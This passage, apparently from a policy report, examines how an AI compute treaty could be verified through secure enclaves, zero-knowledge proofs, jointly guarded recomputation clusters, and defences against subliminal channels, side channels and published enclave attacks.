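Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a standard puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that takes both balances, outputs only who has more, and then deletes everything. Before sending a balance, each millionaire uses attestation to check that the enclave is running that program.

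Testing an AI model is harder because the code may be secret as well as the data. The host's code reveals the model's architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal the evaluator's methods. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. The approved functions are elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out of the enclave. Each side therefore knows that the other's hidden code can't transmit its secrets, even without reading that code.

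*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a simpler version tried in 2024 by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology data set stood in for the Institute's confidential questions. Each side published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. An H100 in Microsoft's cloud received the model and the questions through encrypted channels, ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

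The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Most of the time was spent getting people to agree, even though everyone was on the same call. The researcher could see the model's architecture, and the participants had no real secrets to lose, so the pilot tested the procedure more than its ability to protect secrets. Trask and colleagues also warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model.

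*Attestable Audits* (2025) added a way for users to check that the model they are using is the one that passed the test. The auditor and the developer load the model, the test code and the data into protected hardware, which runs the test and signs the result. They then publish the signed result in a register that users can consult. The prototype ran typical benchmarks this way on Llama-3.1, whose weights Meta had already made public.

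In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on an H100. AVERI's questions, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

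That assurance still depended heavily on Google. Rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so some of its code was neither open to inspection nor restricted to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the cloud operating system's builds, which require private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the gaps in the code, the builds and the attestation, and plan to work on them. Their paper reports no test scores. The experiment is good evidence that a company and an evaluator on friendly terms can work this way, but rival governments would need those gaps closed first.

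In a treaty version, the enclave could publish only the hash of the weights and whether the model had stayed below an agreed score. That would make it much harder for an evaluator to smuggle out pieces of the weights disguised as results.

### What the hardware could do in 2026

Protection that covers only one chip would be of little use for a threshold run. Nvidia's documents show that by April 2026, confidential computing on GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, supported workloads on several of them. Ansari, writing that month, repeats an outdated statement from 2024 that it did not yet do so.

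On the H100 and its successor, the H200, a special mode protects eight GPUs and the four switches between them as one unit. But to improve performance, Nvidia left out encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, so an engineer with access to the server might be able to read that traffic. Nvidia's release notes (2025) listed the newer B200 for single-GPU use only, but its current list of supported platforms also includes the B200 for multi-GPU use. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that servers with the B200 or B300 can protect up to eight GPUs and encrypt the NVLink traffic.

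Nvidia says its latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production and extends confidential computing to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection between them.

Even so, a run on 50,000 GPUs would fill 695 of these racks. The rule program could easily collect signed certificates from all of them, since a certificate is small. It would be harder to encrypt the training traffic between racks and prove which racks took part, without slowing the run. Trask and colleagues still describe protected clusters of many machines as their next milestone, and they need such clusters only for testing models, which usually takes far fewer chips than training.

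The available measurements show low overhead, but they are narrow in scope. Nvidia ran Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion weights, on B300 GPUs with confidential computing on and off. Across 14 combinations of text length and number of simultaneous users, protection reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, averaging about 4 per cent. Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting data and commands on their way to the GPU, so it shrinks when each command starts a larger piece of work.

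A slowdown of 4 per cent would add less than three days to the 61-day run. But Nvidia measured the slowdown in using a finished model, and the slowdown in training could be different because the chips exchange far more data. Nvidia also sells the product it was testing. *Double Blind Evals* gives a figure of less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article and not from the Gemini test, so it is not independent confirmation.

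Many older chips would remain in use for years after a treaty took effect. Several research teams have already published attacks on enclaves, and Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips might need replacing. But they also think features built into chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method of checking claims about AI work.

### The power to block work

Some versions of these devices could enforce a treaty as well as check it. With different software, a guarantee processor that can stop a forbidden training run can also stop any other computation. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip falls to one per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Whoever issued the licences could threaten another country's banks, hospitals and armed forces. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that concentrates such power, and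 Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing backdoors.

Petrie and colleagues defend enforcement by arguing that preventing a violation is worth more than detecting it afterwards if the violation could do irreversible damage or make the violator too powerful to punish. To guard against coercion, they propose that a new rule take effect only if k out of n authorised parties sign it. Chips might have to install an update every three months to keep working, but their owners could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on the size of a cluster.

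How well this works depends on how many states hold keys and how many must sign. If only the United States and China hold keys and both must sign, neither can impose a rule on the other. But either can refuse to sign the next update, and three months later the other's chips would have to fall back on the basic rules. Ordinary business could continue under those rules, but a low enough limit on cluster size would rule out a threshold run, even one the host had properly declared. If five states hold keys and any three can sign, no single state can block an update, but three can impose a rule on the other two. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such shared control in detail.

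The device in the running example doesn't need to be able to block runs, because the example permits declared threshold runs. It only has to count and report, and the governments can decide how to respond to a breach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats enforcement as optional. A device that only reports could also respond more mildly to tampering, by erasing its signing key but leaving the AI chip working. A careless technician then couldn't destroy an expensive processor, and the verifier would still notice that the chip had stopped producing certificates.

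## Cryptographic proofs and recomputation in jointly guarded clusters

A verdict computed inside the host's chips depends on protections that the host's engineers can attack in private. Two other methods don't rely on those protections. In one, the host attaches a mathematical proof to its declaration. In the other, a small cluster guarded by both sides reruns random samples of the declared work and reports whether the results match.

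### Proving a statement without revealing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a host has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to prove to a colour-blind verifier that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red. The verifier takes a ball in each hand, puts her hands behind her back and randomly decides whether to swap the balls. She shows them again, and the host tells her whether she swapped them.

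*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest host can convince an honest verifier. In the ball example, a host that sees two colours always answers correctly. Soundness means that a host has only a negligible chance of proving something false. If both balls were red, the host would have to guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. She already knew whether she had swapped the balls, so the answers don't help her tell which one is red.

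To prove an AI computation, the host first commits to the weights and data, then rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. Most of these equations are long sums, because each entry in a product of two tables is a sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure called sumcheck, in which the verifier sends random numbers and the host replies with short formulas. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a host that started from a wrong total will almost certainly contradict itself. The random numbers can instead come from hashing the exchange so far, which lets the host produce the whole proof alone.

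A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a certain output from a certain input. A proof of training shows that a particular set of hidden weights came from committed data by an agreed procedure. It has to cover every training step, including the model's predictions, the calculation of how each weight contributed to the errors, and the change made to each weight. In the running example, the proof could also count the operations and disclose only that the total is below 10^26. But it would cover only the declared run, not unreported jobs on the same chips.

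Liang and colleagues propose a more modest scheme, in which the host proves only its model's score on a test. The host commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the host can't adjust the model to suit the test. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. But the proof doesn't show how the host made the weights, so it would suit a limit on capabilities better than a limit on computing operations.

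### How far the proofs are from a threshold run

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. The first practical proofs of training, in 2023, covered only a simple statistical model (logistic regression) with about a thousand weights. In 2024, Kaizen proved training steps for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights.

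Later work has focused on language models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves inference and also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.6 MB |
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s | Under 200 kB |
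| VeriLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | – |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 18–21 MB |
| Sable (2026) | One pass over 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 141 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | One pass over 1,024 tokens | 401 billion, 16 billion of them active | About 9 s | 19 MB |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures come from different hardware, settings and levels of security. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate measurements of its parts. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one generated token per pass.

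Two other results need similar caution. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) took 17 to 31 seconds per step and folded the steps into a single 4.1 MB proof that a laptop could check in 0.2 seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, however, it doesn't report the size of the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) was applied to a model with 70 billion weights, but it proved only a sample of the layers, and only in a single run.

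At the working speed assumed earlier, thirty thousand H100s complete 10^26 operations in about 97 days. VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step itself. At that ratio, the same cluster would need about 260 years to prove the whole run, and ordinary training should be even harder to prove because it changes every weight. Kaizen was much further from being practical. If its proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving a single step for a model with 500 billion weights would take 1.4 years.

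FlashProve comes closer, at 111 tokens a second. Counting two operations per active weight for each token, that is about 3.6 × 10^12 proved operations a second, 110 times slower than an H100's normal speed. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need 29 years to prove 10^26 operations. But these figures are for inference, and nobody has proved the training of a large model with a slowdown anywhere near that small.

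A verifier can instead ask for proofs of a random sample of steps. If a fraction f of all the steps is false and she checks n steps, the chance of finding at least one false step is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With one false step in a hundred, 300 checks give her a 95 per cent chance. A run on 34 trillion tokens, at 16 million tokens a step, has about 2.1 million steps. If proving a step takes a thousand times as much computation as running it, proving 300 steps would take 14 per cent as much computation as the whole run, which is a lot but conceivable.

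In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose reducing the computation needed for proofs further by proving only random entries of the tables computed in a sampled step. The host would repeat the step on its own chips and supply the intermediate values, and the proof would show that these match earlier commitments and that the chosen entries are correct. They estimate that preparing for such checks would slow training by about 2 to 10 per cent, not counting the proofs, and that a usable prototype is about three years away. Nobody has yet tested the whole design. It also does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, which excludes many of today's most advanced models.

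### Repeating random samples

Recomputation avoids the extra computation that proofs require by repeating the sampled work. Suppose a host declares the run just described, with 500 billion weights and 2.1 million steps. The host commits beforehand to the data, the software and the initial weights, and sends the verifier a hash of the new weights after each step.

A host could invent a consistent series of hashes for work that its chips never did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore put taps on the data centre's network cables, as does *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. In the latter design, a tap is a simple device that nobody can reprogram. It hashes the passing data and sends out only the hashes, which the host checks against its own copy of the traffic. This gives the verifier something close to the independent recording that missile monitors had.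 Training is harder to tap than inference, because the chips exchange far more data with one another.

The verifier later picks 300 steps at random. For each, the host brings the earlier weights, the batch of data and the software settings into the guarded cluster. The cluster hashes this material to confirm that it is what the host committed to, repeats the step, and compares the result with the hash of the new weights. *A system overview* proposes building three small clusters of different makes inside the host's data centre, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each is cut off from outside networks except for a few monitored links. A message leaves only if all three clusters agree, and both sides see it.

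Few countries can make fast AI chips that they fully trust. The design therefore allows an untrusted chip to do the heavy arithmetic while a simple trusted device compares the chip's results with those the host claimed. The chip never receives the claimed results, so it can't match them without doing the computation.

Repeating 300 steps takes only about 10,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 128 H100s could complete in a little over three days. Even with three clusters, the total is 0.04 per cent of the compute used in the original run. Detecting larger deceptions takes fewer samples, as in the earlier example of ten sealed weekly records.

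A matching recomputation doesn't prove that the work took all the hours the host declared. A host could report 100 hours for a job that takes 60 and use the other 40 for a secret run. The guarded cluster can time the job, but Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed of a workload as an open problem. They also list detecting code and data designed to evade a check that repeats only part of the work.

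### Storage, keys and erasure

In *A system overview*, the host stores the records itself, and they never leave its site, even when encrypted. If the host encrypts them, it can hold the only key. The verifier doesn't need one because she already has the hashes, and the host fails the check if it withholds a chosen record or supplies one that doesn't match its hash.

Managing keys is harder if several sites share one guarded cluster, because the host must then send encrypted records to a place it doesn't fully control. The two sides could split the key between their devices so that neither could open the records alone, but this would protect the records only until the cluster decrypted them. *A system overview* does not settle the transfer procedure. Putting a cluster at every site would avoid the transfer but give the guards more places to protect.

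The volume of data also causes difficulties. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from the last 100 steps, about 100 terabytes in this example. A large data centre can easily store that much, but each step lasts only about four seconds, so the verifier would have to tell the host which step to check within six and a half minutes of that step. For older steps, the host could replay the run from a saved state up to the chosen step. Saving the full state of the run, about 8 terabytes, every thousand steps would take up 17 petabytes in total, and each replay could occupy the entire training cluster for up to an hour.

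After the check, the host will want the guarded machines erased. One method is to fill all their memory with random data that they can't compress, then request the values at random positions within a strict time limit. A machine that kept something else would have no room for part of the random data. The weights in this example occupy about a terabyte, or a tenth of the memory in 128 H100s, so thirty requests would detect a retained copy with 96 per cent probability. Detecting one retained gigabyte with similar confidence would take about 30,000 requests, and this method has almost no chance of detecting a 32-byte encryption key.

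The method also fails if the machine can fetch answers from elsewhere, so the parties have to disconnect it or measure its response times very precisely. *A system overview* estimates that erasing working memory would take tens of minutes and erasing disks hours, and notes that flash storage may contain spare capacity that nobody can overwrite. A cautious host would keep permanent storage out of the guarded cluster as far as possible and never let the machines leave.

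If everything works, the sampling reveals little, because the verifier learns only that 300 random steps matched, as she expected. She may learn more from the hashes the taps send, since their number shows how much data crossed the cables unless the taps send them at a fixed rate. A device could also be rigged to leak information by giving a result that doesn't match the others. *A system overview* counts each such mismatch as a leak of one bit and proposes an agreed limit on these faults. The limit should be low, because a single deliberate fault among 300 checks can carry about eight bits through the choice of which check fails.

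### Rounding errors and the cost of exact repetition

Recomputation by hash works only if the same step always gives exactly the same weights, which AI chips don't ordinarily guarantee. They round after each addition, so the order matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. A difference in the last digit changes the hash completely, so an honest host would fail the check.

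Forcing every chip to use a fixed order would slow the whole fleet so that the verifier could repeat a tiny sample of its work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when training a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. A cluster of thirty thousand would need roughly 500 to 2,500 more chips to compensate. The loss could be much worse when developers split each layer of a model across several chips, because exact repetition then reduced the communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent. The proposed remedy is special software that nobody has yet written.

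*A system overview* replies that the host can record the order of the additions instead of changing it. Most of what determines the order in inference stays fixed, including the chip model, the software and the division of work between chips. Only the number of requests processed together varies, and the host can log that as a single number. The guarded cluster can then imitate the original order on different hardware. An emulator has done this for a model with 4 billion weights, though its developer hadn't optimised it for speed. This answers the objection well for inference but less well for training. The host must still avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that most of the slowdown they measured came from making one such calculation repeatable.

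The verifier could also accept results that nearly match its own. In many cases, statistical tests can already distinguish rounding differences from the use of another model, and repeating only one training step keeps the differences from building up. But a tolerance would let the host alter the work slightly, and the digits that don't match could carry hidden messages. A treaty might reasonably require exact matches for declared threshold runs and accept close matches for everything else.

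Most zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so they verify the computation of a slightly altered model. Sable's version of a model with 32 billion weights chose the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. Either the host would have to use the altered model, or the verifier would have to accept a proof about a model that is only similar to the one in use.

### Comparison with verdicts from the chip

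| | Verdict from the chip | Zero-knowledge proof | Guarded cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker, and that nobody has altered the chip or stolen its keys | The mathematics, the checking software and an independent record of the work | Her own machines, the guards and an independent record of the work |
| Cost | About 4 per cent in Nvidia's inference tests | Roughly 100 to 1,000 times the work proved | The sampled work again in each cluster, plus guards and exact repetition |
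| What could leak | Whatever a flawed chip or program lets out | Usually the model's architecture | Everything in the samples, if isolation fails |

Most proofs reveal the model's architecture because it determines the equations, which the verifier has to know. *A system overview* cites a method that hides the architecture, but only for image-recognition models. Some faster checks reveal even more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion weights. Its own method took milliseconds but had to include some of the weights in the proof.

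For the running example, the guarded cluster is the more realistic choice over the next few years. It adds little computation and can work with chips already in use. Securing it physically is the hard part, because guards would have to watch the building, everyone who enters it and every cable for as long as secrets remained inside. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and nobody has built a cluster of this kind for rival states.

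The parties wouldn't have to choose permanently between recomputation and proofs. *A system overview* proposes starting with guarded clusters and moving to proofs if they come to require little enough computation, using the same hashes for both. If the host had to keep the old records, the verifier could demand proofs about them years later. A host that had secretly tampered with the cluster's machines to obtain a false match would therefore also need records that could pass a later proof.

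## How verification equipment can leak the secrets it handles

Taps, guarded clusters and attesting chips all put equipment that the verifier helped design close to the host's secrets. A hostile verifier could hide information in the messages the host has agreed to pass on. It could also learn secrets from signals that any working computer gives off, such as changes in its power draw. American weapons scientists found the danger of hidden messages in a plan for counting missiles.

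### Ten hidden bits and a thousand silos

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a procedure to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons was a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons. A retelling on ScienceBlogs puts the number of missiles at 100. Trucks would constantly drive between the silos, some carrying missiles and others dummy loads, so that a Soviet surprise attack would have to destroy all 1,000 silos.

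Each silo would have contained a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviet Union. When Moscow asked for a count, the Americans would have entered a Soviet-supplied value into each unit. The unit would have output a signed message, either "missile" or "no missile", which the Americans would have sent to Moscow. More than 100 "missile" messages would have proved a breach.

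Other experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, where Simmons noticed that the Soviet module could hide extra information in the signature. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo, because ten bits have 1,024 combinations. A hundred "missile" replies could then have given Moscow a list of targets. The module would also have needed a way to determine its location, since only the Americans knew which serial number belonged to which silo. According to ScienceBlogs, the NSA believed the method would work in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice.

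The history is less certain than the mathematics, since Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. A reader of ScienceBlogs doubted that SALT II limited Minuteman missiles and suggested that Simmons meant the MX, a newer missile. The United States never used the scheme, apparently because of its cost.

### Messages the host can read but not forge

The host must be able to read everything the verification equipment sends out of its territory, while the verifier must be sure that the host has not forged or altered it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces these requirements to plans for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, anyone who can decrypt a message can also forge one. The verifier would therefore have to withhold the key until the message had been sent, and the host would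 find out too late if it contained anything other than the agreed data. With two different keys, the device can encrypt with a secret key while the host holds the matching decryption key from the start. The host can then read each message before forwarding it, but can't forge one.

The receiver recognises a genuine message by an expected pattern in the decrypted text. In Simmons's example, the message is 48 bits of information followed by 16 zeros. If the host sent a random 64-bit string instead, the chance that it would decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is one in 65,536 (2^16).

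Now suppose that two encrypted strings decrypt to "no missile". The host decrypts the one the device produces, finds the message it expected, and passes the string on. The receiver gains one hidden bit by noting which of the two strings arrived. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, and the host can miss it even after reading the whole message.

In this version, hidden bits make forgery easier. One hidden bit requires two acceptable strings for each message, which doubles the host's chance of a successful forgery to one in 32,768. Ten hidden bits would require 1,024 strings for each message and raise the chance to one in 64, which no verifier should accept.

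Some digital signatures remove that cost. In a method by the cryptographer Taher Elgamal, the device picks a new random number r for every signature, calculates x from it, and then finds y so that

m = ux + ry

where m is the message, u is the secret signing key, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large public number. The signature consists of x and y. Outsiders can't feasibly work back from x to r. But anyone who knows u can solve the equation for r, so a rigged device can use a hidden message as r. The signature remains valid and no easier to forge. About a third of the signed message is then available for the hidden one, as much as the open message itself takes up. By 1998, Simmons wrote, the most popular signature methods could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

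A verdict under an AI treaty needs only one bit, so a signature with 200 hidden bits would carry far more than the treaty permits. Leaking a model with 500 billion weights, which occupy about 8 × 10^12 bits, would still take about 40 billion such signatures. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in two. If the verifier had already copied the host's encrypted weights by some other means, two monthly verdicts could give it the key to read them. A host should therefore keep its keys away from whatever device signs the verdict.

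### What power and traffic can reveal about a model

A side channel is unintended evidence of a computation, such as power draw, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Verification equipment can leak secrets this way even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, a power meter working as intended may do so if it takes readings often.

In the earlier example, thirty thousand H100s train a model with 500 billion weights, and each training step lasts about four seconds. Power usually dips when the chips wait to exchange results, so a fast meter could reveal the length of a step. In the simplest arrangement, each copy of the model also sends one correction per weight at every step, so a tap that only counted bytes could reveal the approximate number of weights. At the working speed assumed earlier, the cluster performs 30,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 4 = 4.8 × 10^19 operations in a step. Each token takes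 six operations for each of the 500 billion weights, so the cluster processes 16 million tokens a step.

The verifier would have learned the model's size and one of the laboratory's training settings without reading any of its data. Encrypting the traffic would not prevent this, because it hides what the chips send but not how much or when. The estimate would be rougher for a real cluster, where developers split the model across chips and so create other kinds of traffic.

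Tests have shown that such signals can at least identify the type of work. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. The programs used the cluster's power consumption and network bandwidth, along with readings of how busy the processor cores and memory were on individual machines. Nobody tried to disguise the work in these tests, and accuracy falls when training is spread over several cloud providers. An observer with these readings could probably tell when a laboratory was training a model, but that would reveal much less than recovering the model itself.

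Recovering weights takes closer access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, which extracted weights by observing encrypted data. The one-line entry doesn't include the size of the models or a success rate, so it is weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions of weights. The underlying weakness is easier to judge, because researchers have since exploited it in attacks on the hardware meant to protect such models.

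### Attacks on secure enclaves

Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory, but on some processors the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted string. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and an observer who reads its encrypted contents four times sees K7, K7, Q2 and K7. She can't decrypt the strings, but she knows that the third value differed from the other three. If she also knows roughly what the program was doing, she can work out a secret from a long series of such patterns.

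In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that exploits this repetition in Intel and AMD processors. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) The attacker needs physical access to the server to attach a small device that records traffic on the memory connection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must also have compromised the core of the operating system, and that the attack takes three minutes. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider, and included second-hand parts.

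The attack exposed cryptographic keys from both makers' latest protections. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. An attacker with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. SecurityWeek reports that the keys also compromised Nvidia's confidential computing, because an attacker could run AI work without protection.

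Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. Both targeted servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The Hacker News describes TEE.fail as the first attack demonstrated on the newer DDR5, so a host that switched to DDR5 servers to avoid the earlier attacks would have faced a new one within weeks.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. That position is reasonable for a commercial cloud, where guards keep strangers away from the machines. It is much less reassuring for a treaty, because the state that owns the building is a potential attacker and can easily get both physical access to the machines and control of the operating system.

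Attackers could exploit other weaknesses without a device on the memory connection. The timeline on Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-only attack to defeat AMD's protection against data tampering. In February 2025 Google found a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code that could let the processors load a malicious version.

Which side a stolen attestation key harms depends on who controls the machine. If the enclave is in the host's building, the host could use the key to forge reports and deceive the verifier. If the enclave is in a foreign or international facility, the host relies on an attestation report to decide whether to send its weights. A verifier with a stolen key could forge that report for an unprotected machine, and the host would then encrypt its weights for a machine that the verifier could read. Google avoided this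 risk in the Gemini test because the enclave ran in its own cloud. Other hosts should insist on the same arrangement until they have better evidence than an attestation report.

### Controlling what leaves the building

The host's first defence is to route every message through a channel it controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host physically limit both the quantity and the content of what monitoring devices send. A host that knows which tests the verifier will run can also predict much of the output and check the message against its prediction. Disconnecting the devices from the internet also makes it harder for the verifier to sabotage a cluster by sending one command to many devices at once.

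The verifier's operators could also carry secrets out, so the host would have to search them for storage devices as they left and make sure their screens showed only permitted information. Someone might still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues note that hosts already accept this risk in their own data centres.

An outlet that only reads messages would miss a subliminal channel. The simplest remedy is a signature method that gives the device no choice of signature. RSA, a widely used method, can be set up so that each message has exactly one valid signature. If the host confirms with the public key that the device produced that signature, the signature can't contain a hidden message. Instructing the device to calculate r by a fixed rule would be weaker protection, because the host couldn't check whether the device had followed the rule without knowing its secret key.

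If the parties prefer a method that needs random numbers, the host can help choose them. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposes that the device first commit to a random number without revealing it. The host then supplies another random number, and the signature must use the product of the two. The device can't control the product because it fixed its number before seeing the host's. The host can't forge a signature because it never holds the secret key. Desmedt describes a similar procedure for the verifier's questions to the device, since a series of supposedly random questions could contain instructions.

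His method leaves a few gaps. A device can leak one bit by causing the host to stop the exchange, although the host will notice and the verifier can't be sure whether the device or the host was responsible. A device can also hide information in its choice of public key. Desmedt considers this a small danger because keys rarely change. But a chip with confidential computing makes a new pair of keys whenever it starts, so frequent restarts would give a rigged chip many chances to leak information this way.

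Desmedt also warns that a device can hide information in the shape of its radio or electrical signal, or in small variations in timing. A device able to transmit at any millisecond within a given second would have 1,000 possible times, enough to identify one of the silos. The outlet should therefore store each verdict, copy its content into a fixed-length message and send that message from the host's own transmitter at a fixed time. The host could delay or withhold a verdict, but the fixed schedule would make this obvious to the verifier.

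Delaying transmission of the verdict by a day would give the host time to examine it. Even a longer delay would barely protect keys or weights, because they may stay valuable for years.

Baker and colleagues propose containing electromagnetic emissions by surrounding a guarded cluster with a metal screen, or Faraday cage, which may have to be large. The cage needs openings for electricity, cooling and people, and each opening needs its own safeguard. The power line also carries the side channel described above.

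### Choosing hardware together

A host also has to consider whether the devices contain anything extra. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same design, which should be as simple as possible and open to inspection. A shared design offers some deterrence because a state that plants a flaw in it would have to install the same flaw in its own data centres. But the verifier could still alter individual devices after both sides approve the design.

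The host could scan all the devices and take apart a random sample. But according to Baker and colleagues, comparing a scanned chip with its published design is an open research problem. They also expect the strictest monitoring to need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of them.

Random sampling protects the host less well than it protects the verifier, because a state that wants to hide a large training run has to falsify the records of thousands of chips, whereas a spy may need only one rigged tap in the right place. Suppose 100 taps in a million are rigged. If the host takes 1,000 apart at random, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a rigged one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to destroy about 30,000.

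The host can reduce its risk by randomly choosing where each tap goes after delivery. A military cluster with 100 taps would then have about a one per cent chance of receiving a rigged tap. A commercial cluster with 30,000 taps could expect three, so it would still depend heavily on the controlled outlet.

### When the defences hide the evidence

The signals that could leak the host's secrets also provide independent evidence that its declarations are true. Several of the obvious defences against leaks would destroy that evidence.

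| Signal | What it could expose | What the verifier loses if the host hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of traffic between chips | Weights, training data and code | A way to compare the declared work with what the chips exchanged |
| Detailed power readings | The rhythm of training, pauses and faults | Signs that a cluster did something other than the declared work |
| Total energy use | How busy the cluster was | A way to find working time missing from the declarations |
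| Timing of reports | The start of a run, outages and repairs | Early notice of a threshold run or a damaged device |

Taps show the problem most directly. Baker and colleagues note that a tap can help check what the chips exchanged only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key. Encrypting the traffic and withholding the key would protect the host from a rigged tap and from ordinary thieves, but would leave the verifier with little more than the traffic's volume and timing.

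Power readings allow more compromise between secrecy and verification. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of a hidden job: the declared work seems unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than that work needs, or the detailed pattern of power use looks wrong for that work. A host could hide the rhythm of its training by running useless calculations during every pause to keep power use constant. But a secret job could run in those pauses instead, and the meter would show no difference.

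The meter could instead release only a monthly total. Thirty thousand H100s draw about 30 megawatts, or 21,600 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs accounted for only 19,440 megawatt-hours, the unexplained tenth would suggest that the equivalent of 3,000 chips had been doing something else. The total would not reveal the four-second steps, but it would also omit the third sign, the detailed pattern, which might have shown what the other work was.

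How coarse the reading can be depends on how much computing power can safely go undetected. At the working speed assumed earlier, 3,000 chips perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in a year, less than the treaty's limit of 10^26. A ten per cent error that hides this many chips at one cluster could therefore be tolerable. The same error at three clusters would be enough to hide a run that reaches the limit, if the host could combine the work. Negotiators would also need to know how often a power reading raises a false alarm, but Ansari found no published study of this rate for AI training.

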